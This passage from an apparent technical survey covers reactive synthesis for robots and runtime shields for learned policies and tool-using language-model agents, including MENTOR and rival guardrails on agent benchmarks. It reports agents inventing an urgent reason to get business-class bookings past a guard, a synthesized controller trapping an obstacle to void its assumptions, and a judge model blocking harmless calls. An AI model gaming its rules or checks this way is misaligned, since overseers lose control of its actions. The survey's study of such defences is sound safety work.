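The agent's regret over T rounds is T times this value minus its expected total reward in the worst environment that M allows. Several models can be true at once. For example, "the panel may do anything" and "the panel moves at least once every ten steps" both hold in a building with a reliable panel. An agent with low regret under every model must do about as well as the highest value guaranteed by any true model, so over many days the courier would learn that waiting ten steps works. For one standard class of problems, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, but their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

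The table shows how many parcels the courier delivers with a simple controller of each kind.

| Method | What the designer must supply besides the rules | Panel never moves | Panel moves with probability 1/100 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard synthesis | Nothing | No controller | No controller |
| Best-effort | Nothing | 0 or 1 | 3 |
| Max-guarantee | Value of each parcel | 1 | 1 |
| Max-observation | Value of each parcel | 2 | 2 |
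| Calling the caretaker | A deadline and a response time | 3, if the caretaker can free the panel | 3, with the same condition |
| MDP | The exact probabilities | 1 | 3 |
| Waiting up to 300 steps | Parcel values and a rough probability | 2 | 2.95 on average |
| Worst case over a set that includes a jammed panel | Parcel values and the set | 2 | 2 |

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, measured how much reward an agent gives up through such caution in a small experiment. An agent repeatedly chose between two arms of a slot machine, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also occasionally lost the agent 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent planned for the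 worst case across both kinds of world. Regret here is how much less reward an agent gets than one that knows which kind of world it is in.

| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
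| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong estimate, but no better than one with the right estimate. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent with the right estimate. It could still learn which arm gave higher rewards, but it then avoided that arm, because in a risky world the higher-reward arm is the trap.

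## Robots built by reactive synthesis

A synthesis game has finitely many states and advances in steps, while a robot moves continuously through a building. Engineers connect the two with an abstraction, a finite model of real places and events. The proof covers only the abstraction, so it applies to the robot only if the sensors and steering behave as the abstraction describes.

### From a map to a moving robot

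*Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) describes every step from a written task to a robot's motion. In its main example, a robot searches four of the twelve regions on a map for a character called Nemo. If it finds him, it must stay where it is and turn its camera on. If he disappears, it must turn the camera off and resume the search.

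The method first divides the floor plan into non-overlapping convex polygons. Each polygon has a variable, r₁ to r₁₂, that is true while the robot is inside it. The game includes which regions are neighbours but not the robot's exact position within a region. For instance, a robot in region 1 can stay there or move to region 9.

Each sensor becomes a true-or-false input, so detecting Nemo is a move by the environment. There is no model of how Nemo behaves. Kress-Gazit and her co-authors assume only that the robot doesn't see him at the start, and that the sensor reading can't change while the robot is outside the four regions it searches:

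G(¬(r₁ ∨ r₃ ∨ r₅ ∨ r₈) → (X nemo ↔ nemo)).

Within these limits the environment may do anything. Nemo may never appear, or he may come and go at the worst possible moments.

The robot's side of the GR(1) formula contains safety guarantees that encode the map (the robot moves only between neighbouring regions and is in exactly one at a time) and the rules about staying put and using the camera. Four liveness guarantees specify the search, GF(r₁ ∨ nemo) and the same for regions 3, 5 and 8. If Nemo never appears, the robot must visit all four regions infinitely often. If he appears and stays, all four guarantees hold while the robot watches him.

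The GR(1) algorithm turns this formula into an automaton. Each state specifies a region and a camera setting, and each transition specifies the sensor reading that triggers it. The algorithm picks transitions that reach the next goal in the fewest steps.

A continuous controller beneath the automaton steers the robot from one region to the next. Kress-Gazit and her co-authors use a method by Conner, Rizzi and Choset that maps the polygon onto a disk, solves Laplace's equation there and maps the solution back. The result is like a smooth slope that runs down to the shared edge. A robot that follows it leaves the region through that edge and no other, wherever it started. Every move in the game therefore corresponds to a motion the robot can carry out. This holds for their simple model of a robot, a point that can instantly move in any direction.

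The robot keeps reading its sensors as it drives, so it can change course partway across a region. An earlier 2007 version of the method read them only when the robot entered a new region. Actions can still lag. If Nemo disappears, the formula requires the camera to be off in the next state, but that state begins only when the robot reaches the next region, so the camera may stay on until then.

In a second example, the robot herds dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting places on a map of 35 regions, attracting them with a bone, a piece of yarn and a flute. Animals may appear anywhere except at the meeting places and may stop following the robot at any time. A third example uses two robots whose controllers are synthesized separately. When the first finds Nemo, it sends a message that the second treats as a sensor input. This approach works as long as the task doesn't require the robots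 to coordinate their timing, such as by reaching a room at the same moment.

All these examples assume perfect sensors and a fully known map. If the robot detects Nemo through a doorway from region 9, its automaton has no transition for that reading, so a sensor with a longer range than the designer assumed can stop the robot. The program also stops with an error if someone moves the robot to another region by hand. Kress-Gazit and colleagues illustrated their controllers with sample runs and left experiments with various robots for later.

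Their program took a few seconds to write out an automaton with a few hundred states, and about an hour for one with 50,000. These figures are now out of date. *Synthesis for Robots*, a review by Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018), describes tools, such as slugs, that solve GR(1) games without listing the states one by one. Two others, LTLMoP and TuLiP, also handle the steps before and after synthesis, from writing the specification to running the controller in simulation or on a physical robot.

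### Explaining why a task is impossible

The first set of herding rules had no solution. One rule required the robot to start herding a cat unless it was already herding a mouse, another required it to start herding a dog unless it was already herding a cat, and a third prohibited herding a dog and a cat together. If a dog and a cat appeared at the same time, the robot had to break one of the three rules. The fix was to add an exception for dogs to the rule about cats.

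With ten rules, a person can find such a conflict by hand. The review by Kress-Gazit and colleagues surveys tools for harder cases. The fix depends on what makes the task impossible.

| Why the task fails | Example | What a tool can suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The rules conflict | A dog and a cat appear together | The smallest change to the specification that makes it realizable |
| The environment can prevent success | A door may stay shut forever | An extra assumption |
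| The robot can't physically carry out the plan | A robot that can't stop has to stay in a small room | A more accurate abstraction |

Tools can also warn about a specification that is too easy, which a robot can meet without doing anything useful. The review's own example of a mail robot comes close to this. Part of its formula reads

GF(package → delivering to office B or C) ∧ GF(¬package → in the mail room).

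This is meant to make the robot deliver a package if it senses one and otherwise go to the mail room. But if the package sensor keeps switching on and off, the first condition holds whenever the sensor is off, and the second whenever it is on. A robot that goes back and forth in the hallway forever therefore satisfies both. The designer can prevent this with a variable that stays true from the moment a package appears until the robot delivers it, like the variable for pending requests described earlier.

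### A robot that cannot stop

The courier's controller makes it wait in room A while the door is shut. A robot that always moves forward at the same speed would have to circle instead, and room A may be too small for its turning radius. If it is, and the abstraction still allows the robot to wait there, the proof that the controller is correct doesn't apply to the real robot.

In *Dynamics-Driven Adaptive Abstraction for Reactive High-Level Mission and Motion Planning*, DeCastro, Raman and Kress-Gazit correct the abstraction whenever it turns out to be wrong. They separate the command to move from its completion, so "head for region 2" is an output of the controller and "the robot is now in region 2" is an input. This makes the robot's own body part of the environment, which determines when the robot arrives and which regions it passes through on the way. They assume that a movement eventually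 finishes if the controller doesn't change the command.

The method works as follows:

1. Start with a simple abstraction in which the robot can move from any region to its neighbours, and synthesize a controller.
2. For each movement in that controller, compute a steering rule and a set of positions and headings that the robot provably won't leave. The sets have to fit together, so that the end of one movement lies inside the start of the next.
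3. If this fails, check whether the robot could complete the movement by passing through other regions. If so, allow the environment to take it through them. If not, delete the movement from the abstraction.
4. Synthesize again, and repeat until every movement works or the task becomes unrealizable.

A movement may fail only when the robot arrives from a certain direction, so the method adds variables that record the robot's previous region. This avoids giving the environment more freedom than necessary.

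The test was an inspection task simulated in Matlab. A robot with a fixed forward speed and a limited turning rate had to patrol four targets and remain at any target where it sensed a defect. The first failure occurred when the controller commanded the robot to stay at a target, which it could do only by looping out through a neighbouring region and back. The method needed seven rounds of synthesis and 57 minutes on a laptop. Computing the steering rules took most of that time, but synthesis also slowed from under a second to 80 seconds as the method added five memory variables.

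The environment could report a defect at any target, but only one at a time and only when the robot was at or next to that target. The model left out false alarms. It also left out wheel slip, because its equations of motion had no random disturbances. DeCastro and colleagues left tests on a physical robot for future work. Their method may fail to find a controller even when one exists, because its sets overestimate where the robot might go.

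Some planners avoid this computationally intensive analysis by searching for a path only when the controller needs one. Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman note in their review that this approach suits complicated robots but weakens or removes the guarantee, since the search may find no path for a movement the controller relies on.

### A robot that traps its neighbour

Even with an accurate abstraction, a robot may win by breaking the assumptions in its specification, as the robot in the two-row maze did. *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) reports the same behaviour on a larger map. The robot patrols between two cells of a 15 × 8 grid that it shares with a moving obstacle, which could be a person or another robot. The specification assumes that the obstacle eventually moves away if the two stay next to each other for a long time.

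When the obstacle is in a corner, the standard GR(1) controller often makes the robot ignore its patrol and trap the obstacle there. The obstacle can then no longer move away, which breaks the assumption. The robot goes straight to its goal only if it is already very close.

The cooperative controller, like the environmentally friendly ones described earlier, may trap the obstacle for a while but not forever. Ehlers and his co-authors also tested a 32 × 32 maze with a door, under the specified assumption that the door keeps opening.

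| Map | Standard controller | Cooperative controller |
|---|---|---|
| 15 × 8 grid | 0.8 s, 83 MB | 1.3 s, 84 MB |
| 32 × 32 maze with a door | 28 s, 205 MB | 464 s, 590 MB |

The maze game has about two million positions, which shows how much the tools had improved since 2009. Cooperation made synthesis about 17 times slower on this map. The delay comes before the robot starts work, so it is probably worth accepting wherever people share the robot's space.

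Ehlers and colleagues computed these controllers but didn't run them on a robot. In their model, the obstacle could move one cell per step as long as it avoided the robot and the walls. The model doesn't cover a person who walks into the robot or one who stands in a corridor all day, and in the second case a cooperative robot may wait forever.

### A surveillance mission with four levels

A robot can cope with more of these failures if it has a weaker mission to fall back on. In *Robust Degradation and Enhancement of Robot Mission Behaviour in Unpredictable Environments*, D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues applied their stacks of controllers to a robot that patrols five regions of a city. When the robot arrives at a region, the environment either rewards or damages it.

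| Level | Mission | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Keep collecting reward 1 and at least one other reward | Each region always gives the same reward |
| 3 | Collect reward 1 within seven actions each time | The robot never misses it more than five times in a row |
| 2 | Keep collecting reward 1 and returning to base | The robot goes where it is told, and region 1 keeps giving the reward now and then |
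| 1 | Avoid the more serious kind of damage | The robot may end up in a neighbouring region, but each region gives only its known rewards and damage |

The whole stack has 2,427 states, and synthesis took about three seconds. The robot starts at level 4. If region 1 gives it the wrong reward once, it drops to level 3. If this continues past the limit, it drops to level 2, where it still pursues reward 1 but without a guaranteed deadline. If it then heads for region 1 and ends up in region 3, it drops to level 1. If damage occurs in a region where none of the models allow for it, the last level switches off and the robot has no guarantees left.

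As in the courier's stack, the lowest controller limits the ones above it. The robot never heads for region 3 at any level, because at level 1 it might slip into region 4 and be damaged there.

Level 3 will eventually fail even if nothing about the city changes. If each visit to region 1 gives the right reward with probability 1/2, the robot misses it six times in a row after 126 visits on average. A long mission therefore needs a way to return to a higher level. D'Ippolito and colleagues leave open when the planner should try to do this. In their example, a person or a learning program first has to establish that the rewards are arriving within the limit again.

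They tested a similar mission on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in an office. The robot worked out its position from landmarks, and when it reached a region, someone showed it a coloured ball that stood for a reward or damage. They first showed it the expected balls, then more damage than the limit allowed. The robot switched to a weaker mission without stopping and went to look for a repair, as that mission required. This confirms that the switch works on hardware, but they don't report a return to the stronger mission in that run. All four models also leave out falls and empty batteries.

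### Adapting to a person and asking for help

All the methods so far prepare the robot's responses to people or other robots in advance. In *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), the robot doesn't know what the person is trying to do. It adapts when it can and otherwise asks for help.

In the first example, a robot arm and a person take turns placing or removing blocks on a 3 × 3 grid. The robot must repeatedly reach a position in which at least four cells are occupied and no two occupied cells share a side. The person tries to fill a diagonal. Standard synthesis finds no controller, because the person can always spoil the pattern.

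Only two kinds of position meet the robot's goal. Either the middle cells of all four sides are occupied, or at least four of the five cells at the corners and centre are. A robot that aims only for the first kind gets stuck, because the person keeps putting a block in the centre, next to all four of the robot's cells. The second kind works for both the robot and the person. Once the person has filled a diagonal, the robot only has to add a block in another corner.

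Gitelson and her co-authors compute two sets of rules, which they call templates, one for the person and one for the robot. The person's template is a permissive assumption with the same building blocks as Nayak's. The robot's template restricts the robot's moves in the same way, and any strategy that follows it wins if the person follows theirs.

The robot adapts by choosing at random among the moves that its template allows, without trying to work out what the person wants. If a plan keeps failing, the game returns to the same position, where the robot may choose a different move. This adaptation is modest, but the guarantee still holds because every allowed move is safe.

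The robot always warns the person about moves that would make its task impossible. It also records how often the person violates the other rules. When this frequency exceeds a threshold α, the robot asks for a specific move, such as removing the centre block, and keeps asking until the frequency falls below α. A person who ignores every request can still block the robot forever.

The block game ran on a real robot arm, a Franka Emika Panda, with a display for the requests. The game had about 7,000 states, and the templates took about 6 seconds to compute. The person could make any legal move, but only on their turn, so the model doesn't cover someone reaching onto the board while the arm is moving. Gitelson et al. present this as a demonstration and give no success rates.

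The reported numbers are for Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two cooks make soup. This game had about 68,000 states and took about 3 minutes to prepare. A program played the person, making random choices in pursuit of its own recipe. Each run lasted until the cooks had delivered ten soups or made 500 moves. There were ten runs for each setting, with α between 0 and 0.10.

| Recipes | The robot wants | The simulated person wants | Result |
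|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 3 onions | 3 onions | Both recipes satisfied throughout, with no requests |
| Compatible | At least 2 | At most 2 | The person always succeeded, and the robot did so in over 70% of runs, or up to 95% with more frequent requests |
| Incompatible | 3 onions | 2 onions | With α = 0.07, about half the soups suited each cook |

When their recipes were incompatible, the cooks took turns, although nobody had programmed them to. They could do this because each only had to make the right soup infinitely often. If every soup had had to follow the robot's recipe, no such compromise would have existed. The even split also depended on the threshold α, with a higher value favouring the person.

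The experiment has no numerical baseline. The closest earlier method, Follow My Advice, gives fixed advice from a strategy computed in advance. Gitelson and colleagues didn't run it because it handles only tasks that end, but they argue that it would make requests even when both recipes are the same. They also didn't test a robot that neither adapts nor makes requests. When the recipes are compatible, a person who wants at most two onions may well make a two-onion soup anyway, so it isn't clear how much of the 70% comes from the robot's adaptation. How real people would respond to the requests in a busy kitchen remains untested.

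### Learning the task from demonstrations

Gitelson and colleagues still need someone to write the robot's own task as a formula. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) learn the task from demonstrations, so the designer writes only the safety rules.

The program first arranges the demonstrated sequences of events in a tree. It then merges states that seem to lead to the same later events, which produces a small automaton that also accepts sequences nobody demonstrated. The automaton's probabilities reflect how often the demonstrators chose each option, and the program treats them as preferences.

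Merging too aggressively can remove important rules. In one test, five demonstrations showed a robot reaching a charging station without touching lava. If it got wet on the way, it dried itself on a carpet before charging. When set to merge cautiously, the program learned that a wet robot must dry off before charging. With a more aggressive setting, it learned only that the robot must reach the charger, so the robot was free to cross lava or charge while wet.

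Watanabe and his co-authors prevent this by labelling each state of the tree with the current state of the written safety rules, which records, for example, whether the robot is still wet. The program may merge two states only if their labels match, so the learned automaton cannot accept a sequence that breaks the rules. With this restriction, even the aggressive setting gave a small automaton with the right behaviour. Removing unsafe sequences after learning also guaranteed safety, but gave a larger automaton and distorted the preferences.

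The safety rules can't correct other mistakes. With the same five demonstrations, the cautious setting also produced a requirement that the robot reach the charger exactly one step after leaving the carpet, because every demonstration with a carpet happened to end that way. More demonstrations would probably fix this. Until then, synthesis guarantees that the robot completes the task it learned, which may differ from the one the demonstrators had in mind.

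The learned automaton then becomes the goal of a game against the environment. The algorithm looks for strategies that always complete the task. For each one, it calculates the most energy or distance the robot could need and the furthest its behaviour could depart from the demonstrators' preferences. It keeps every strategy that can't be improved on one measure without doing worse on the other, and the user chooses among them.

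In one simulation, an underwater robot had to visit a shipwreck and catch up with a school of fish that could swim anywhere. One strategy guaranteed that the robot would use at most 40 units of energy. Another followed the preferences more closely but could use up to 59. In 1,000 runs in which the environment behaved randomly, the robot always stayed within these limits. These runs test the program more than the theory, because random behaviour is rarely as difficult to handle as an adversary's could be.

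Watanabe and his co-authors also used a Franka arm for two tasks. In the first, the arm learned to build an arch after nine demonstrations, one of them deliberately bad, and used the fastest method demonstrated. In the second, it mixed a cocktail from three bottles beside a person who could borrow them. The third bottle had to come last, and the demonstrators preferred to start with the first. The game had 17,662 states, and computing the strategies took almost ten minutes.

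| Order of bottles | Worst-case distance cost | Worst-case preference cost | Costs if nobody interferes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, first, third | 4.41 | 12.65 | 3.44 and 7.83 |
| First, second, third | 4.68 | 10.88 | 3.45 and 7.21 |

Lower values are better. If nobody interferes, the preferred order is better because it follows the preferences more closely and adds only 0.01 to the distance. The other order's only advantage is a shorter maximum distance if the person does interfere. Planning for interference also changed how the robot moved. In one run, the robot shifted the third bottle so that it would have less distance to travel if the person borrowed the first, which the person then did.

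These limits hold only if the person never takes a bottle while the robot is holding one, borrows each bottle at most once, and returns it within two of the robot's actions. The model does not cover interventions that break these rules, and Watanabe and colleagues list recovery from them as future work.

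## Shields for learned policies and language-model agents

The robots in the previous section ran controllers that an algorithm derived from a written or learned statement of the task. A complete statement of good behaviour is usually too hard to write for a driving policy learned by trial and error, or for a language model that handles office requests, but people can often list a few rules that the agent must never break. For such agents, researchers mostly use synthesis to build a shield like the mine pump's, which overrules the agent only when an action would break a rule.

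### The winning region as a filter

A shield allows every action that is certain to keep the play inside the winning region. For the courier robot, that region is battery ≥ 2 · distance. A step may use two units of battery, so the shield allows an action only if the condition would still hold after that loss. Moving out from distance d to d + 1 therefore requires battery − 2 ≥ 2(d + 1), or battery ≥ 2d + 4.

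| Action at distance d in the corridor | Charge the shield requires |
|---|---|
| Move one place further from the dock | 2d + 4 |
| Wait | 2d + 2 |
| Move one place towards the dock | 2d |

On a trip from the dock, the shield therefore blocks any move beyond distance 2, the safe range found earlier. Every state in the region meets the third condition, so the robot can always turn back and the agent always has at least one allowed action.

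This filter is as permissive as a worst-case guarantee allows. A strategy wins a safety game from inside the region exactly when it never makes a move that leaves the region. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) starts from this known result. The agent can search the remaining strategies for the one that is fastest or uses the fewest resources, and the shield works without information about how the agent chooses.

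### From chips to learning agents

Shields were first added to hardware designs. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed them as a way to enforce a few critical properties on designs that were too complex for a model checker or whose supplier kept the source code secret. Synthesizing the whole design would have required a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the design itself. A shield's size depends only on the critical properties.

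One example is a shield for a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may use pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather. The shield enforces three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The shield must correct a wrong output in the same time step, since it can't halt the lights, and it should change the controller's output as little as possible.

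The second requirement is difficult because the shield has to guess which output was intended. If the farm road has green and the controller then gives green to both roads, the shield can switch either the highway alone or both roads to red. Either could be the intended output, so the shield tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. Once a violation is unavoidable, the shield may depart from the controller's output for at most k steps in a row. If a second violation occurs in that time, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer limits the size of its changes.

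Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied shielding to agents that learn by trying actions and collecting rewards. The shield also protects the agent during training, when it makes most of its mistakes. In one example, an agent learns to run a 100-litre hot-water tank cheaply. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each time the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

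The resulting shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. The valve must also stay open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow can drain 3 litres. The game has 602 states and leaves out the heater, whose energy use the agent learns for itself.

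The shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before each choice, or it can check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement also works for a policy trained without a shield. If the agent was trained with such corrections, the shield has to stay in place after training, because the final policy may still choose unsafe actions.

A shield is only as reliable as its model of the environment. If the tank behaves in a way the model excludes, Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won, and their shield allows every action from then on. The adaptive shield for the mine pump, described earlier, was an attempt to fix this weakness.

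By 2026 the theory had been extended in many ways, but few people who train agents used it. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, blame a lack of convenient tools and the effort of building models. Their library, TempestPy, connects shield synthesis to Gymnasium, a widely used Python interface for training environments. TempestPy computes a risk for each action: the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold set by the user. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

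A threshold above zero removes some of the caution that halved the courier's range. Suppose each step has a 1 in 100 chance of using two units. If a robot at distance 2 with 6 units moves to distance 3, its risk of being stranded is about 4 in a million, so a threshold of 1 in 1,000 allows the move. If it then tries to move to distance 4 with 5 units left, the risk is nearly 5%, so the shield blocks it. But the threshold applies to each action separately, so a robot that makes the trip to distance 3 often enough will eventually be stranded.

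In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tests, an agent had to cross a grid without being caught by a patrolling opponent. With a shield that used a threshold of zero and modelled the opponent as an adversary, the agent soon learned to reach its goal and avoid capture. The opponent kept catching the unshielded agent throughout training. The tool lists the states of its models one by one, which limits it to small problems.

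### Safe but stuck

A courier that never leaves its dock satisfies the battery rule, so the shield never interferes with it. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) note that a safety shield can prevent a simulated lunar lander from crashing but can't make it land on the designated pad.

No single action violates a liveness property, so a list of forbidden actions is a poor way to enforce progress. Forbidding the courier to wait at an open door would get it to room B but would also exclude many acceptable strategies.

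Strategy templates, which the robot arm in the block game also used, solve this by applying Nayak's building blocks to the controller's own moves. These building blocks are unsafe moves, co-live moves (allowed only finitely often) and live groups. The courier's live group contains the move of driving through the open door, so the robot may wait at the door any finite number of times.

In the worst case, computing a template takes no longer than the standard algorithms take to solve the same game. Templates for several goals can usually be combined without solving a new game. The combination can fail even when a winning strategy exists, but Anand, Nayak and Schmuck found the full winning region in all 1,400 of their test games.

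STARs, short for "strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields", enforce a template on a policy that chooses its actions at random with certain probabilities. At each step, the shield adjusts the weight μ(a) of every action a:

- An unsafe action gets weight 0.
- An action in a live group gets μ(a) + γ · n, where n counts how often the agent has passed up the whole group since it last took one of its actions.
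- A co-live action gets μ(a) − γ · n, where n counts how often the agent has taken it.

The shield then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, drops any action whose share is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again. The parameter γ sets how strongly the shield influences the agent's choice of action, and the user can change it while the agent is running.

Suppose the courier's policy drives through an open door only 1% of the time and otherwise waits. With γ = 0.1, the weight of driving after ten refusals is 0.01 + 0.1 · 10 = 1.01, against 0.99 for waiting, so the robot drives with a probability of about 50%. With θ = 0.05, waiting is no longer an option after 188 refusals, so the robot must drive. The counter then returns to zero.

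Anand, Nayak and colleagues tested this on 383 grid worlds, where a robot had learned to collect rewards and the shield had to make it keep visiting a certain region. They compared STARs with a simpler method that adds random moves until the robot reaches the region by accident. While collecting a similar reward, the robot with STARs visited the region much more often. They didn't compare STARs with the most similar earlier shields, because the tools for those shields weren't accessible.

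### Guards for agents that use tools

A language-model agent acts by writing tool calls. Each call names a tool, such as one for booking flights, and fills in arguments such as the destination and the class. A program executes the call and returns the result, often as text. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out that training a model to follow rules only makes violations less likely, so it recommends symbolic guardrails, which apply explicit rules outside the model.

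Existing guards combine rules and models in different ways. DynaGuard asks a second language model to judge each call. AgentSpec checks calls against rules written in a special-purpose language. Progent also checks calls against rules, but lets a language model rewrite the rules during the run. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) describes ShieldAgent as turning safety policies into logical rules with probabilities attached.

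MENTOR, which Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, present, is the one that stays closest to reactive synthesis. It starts from a procedural manual written for human staff. In the main example, an agent books business trips under three rules:

1. Check the distance before any booking.
2. Don't book flights for trips under 500 km.
3. Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

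A language model translates the manual once, and the result then serves every task. Rules about order become LTL formulas over finite traces. The first rule, for a route from x to y, is

¬(train booked(x, y) ∨ flight booked(x, y)) W distance checked(x, y),

where W is the "weak until" operator from the server example. Each route has its own copy, so checking Toronto–Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. The second rule is G(short(x, y) → G ¬flight booked(x, y)). An agent could satisfy both by checking the distance and stopping, so the specification also contains an obligation: F(train confirmed(x, y) ∨ flight confirmed(x, y)).

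Rules about arguments, such as the one on business class, become constraints for the solver Z3. LTL can't express these rules directly because arguments can be arbitrary text or numbers. Z3 can also search for permitted values when the agent proposes forbidden ones.

The LTL formulas define a game in which the agent chooses the next tool call and the environment chooses its result. Each position in the game records what the rest of the interaction must satisfy. For each position, a strategy template marks which calls are unsafe and which make progress towards an obligation not yet met. Because the template covers only the choice of tool, MENTOR checks the arguments separately.

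At run time, another language model, the labeller, translates free text into events that the game can use. It turns the traveller's request into a structured record of the route, the class and whether there is an urgent reason. When the distance tool returns a sentence, the labeller records only whether the trip is at least 500 km. All later decisions about calls follow fixed rules.

Suppose an employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason.

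| Proposed call | MENTOR's response |
|---|---|
| Book a train | Blocked, with advice to check the distance first |
| Check the distance | Allowed. The result is 700 km, and a reminder says that a booking is still due |
| Book a business-class flight | Blocked, with advice to make the same call with economy class |
| Book an economy flight | Allowed, and the confirmation fulfils the obligation |
| End the task | Allowed now, but blocked at every earlier step |

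The prompt shield sends this advice to the agent as text. The token shield also changes the probabilities of the next token while the agent writes a call. It gives probability 0 to tokens that can lead only to unsafe tools, and raises the probability of calls that make progress. As in STARs, the boost grows each time the agent passes up such a call. The token shield works only if the developer can access the model's token probabilities, and it needs a new implementation for each call format.

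### Possible or guaranteed compliance

In the battery game, an action is safe if the controller can force the specification to hold afterwards. Anand and colleagues use a weaker standard for MENTOR, where a call is safe if at least one compliant way to complete the task still exists after it. They describe unsafe calls as those that break a rule immediately or "later unavoidably", and their appendix doesn't define the term further. So after a safe call, compliance is possible, but the agent may be unable to force it.

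The travel example makes sense only under this weaker standard, unless the game contains an unstated assumption that bookings eventually succeed. The airline's system could reject every booking, so no agent can force a confirmation. Under the stricter standard, the task would be unrealizable from the start, and the shield would have no safe calls to recommend.

For the courier, the two standards correspond to the 25 states of the winning region and the 35 states of the cooperative region. A shield based on the cooperative region could let the robot drive to distance 4, from which a single high-energy step on the way home would strand it.

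An office agent could get into similar trouble. Suppose its manual says that paying a hotel deposit obliges it to obtain a confirmed room at that hotel. MENTOR's definition permits the payment while the hotel might still have rooms. If the hotel turns out to be full, the agent can't meet that obligation. A shield with the stricter standard would require the agent to secure the room first. The designer could write that rule into the specification, but would have to foresee the problem.

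### How much MENTOR helps

Anand and colleagues report Pass^5, the probability that all five runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. This strict measure suits a company that needs the same procedure followed every time. Their two main benchmarks are MANTRA, with four sets of tasks, and AgentOrca, with two. The table shows some of the largest and smallest gains.

| Agent | Tasks | No shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
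|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | AgentOrca, bank | 0% | 76% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | AgentOrca, healthcare | 0% | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen3.6 (27 billion parameters) | AgentOrca, bank | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | MANTRA, τ²-airline | 34% | 61% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MANTRA, τ²-retail | 23% | 26% | not tested |

The last gain is well within the noise, since each score has a standard error of 6 points. On the AgentOrca tasks, agents that already followed the procedures had little room to improve. In τ²-retail, even the shielded agents failed most of the time.

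Anand and colleagues also compared MENTOR with three other guards on MANTRA. These are the scores for Gemma 4, a small open model, on two of the four task sets.

| Guard | Operations | τ²-retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 16% |
| AgentSpec | 62% | 19% |
| Progent | 47% | 21% |
| DynaGuard | 28% | 19% |
| MENTOR, prompt shield | 72% | 40% |
| MENTOR, token shield | 57% | 25% |

Blocking alone often isn't enough, as individual runs show. AgentSpec stopped the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but it didn't suggest an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. DynaGuard once blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because its judge had misread the manual and required the user's confirmation. Progent checked only that the cabin class was a valid option, so it allowed business-class requests for which agents had invented an urgent reason. MENTOR takes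 the reason from the traveller's request, so inventing one doesn't help the agent.

AgentSpec is more competitive with MENTOR than it appears in the table. In single runs of the Operations tasks, Qwen3.6 succeeded 84% of the time with AgentSpec and 79% with MENTOR's prompt shield. MENTOR's translation process generated the AgentSpec rules for these tests, and it did about as well as AgentSpec's own rule generator in a separate comparison.

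A second set of scores in the appendix, for the same agents and tasks, also makes the τ²-retail result look less certain. In that set, the prompt shield raises Gemma 4's score only from 18% to 25%, and Qwen3.6's from 39% to 40%. Scores for unshielded agents differ by up to 19 points between the two sets, and the paper doesn't explain why. Such differences are much too small to explain the weaker agents' gains on AgentOrca.

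A shield's advice helps only if the agent follows it. In one task, Llama 3.1 had to check an inventory before giving food to a patient with low magnesium. The prompt shield blocked the food and suggested the check, but the agent kept repeating blocked calls until the run ended. With the token shield, it couldn't write the blocked call, so it checked the inventory and treated the patient. Stronger agents generally did better with the prompt shield.

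A third benchmark, SOP-Bench, was unsuitable because its scorer ignores the arguments of tool calls. In its patient-intake tasks, an unshielded Qwen3 registered patients with details that didn't match the earlier lookups in 68% of the runs counted as successes. With the prompt shield, none of the runs counted as successes had this fault.

### Why failures remain

MENTOR's decisions follow fixed rules, but language models write those rules and supply the facts. During translation, one model writes the specification and a second produces sample interactions, which it labels as compliant or not. A program reports where the specification and the labels disagree, and the models revise their work until the two match or they reach a limit. Agreement on these samples is evidence, but not proof, that the specification fits the manual.

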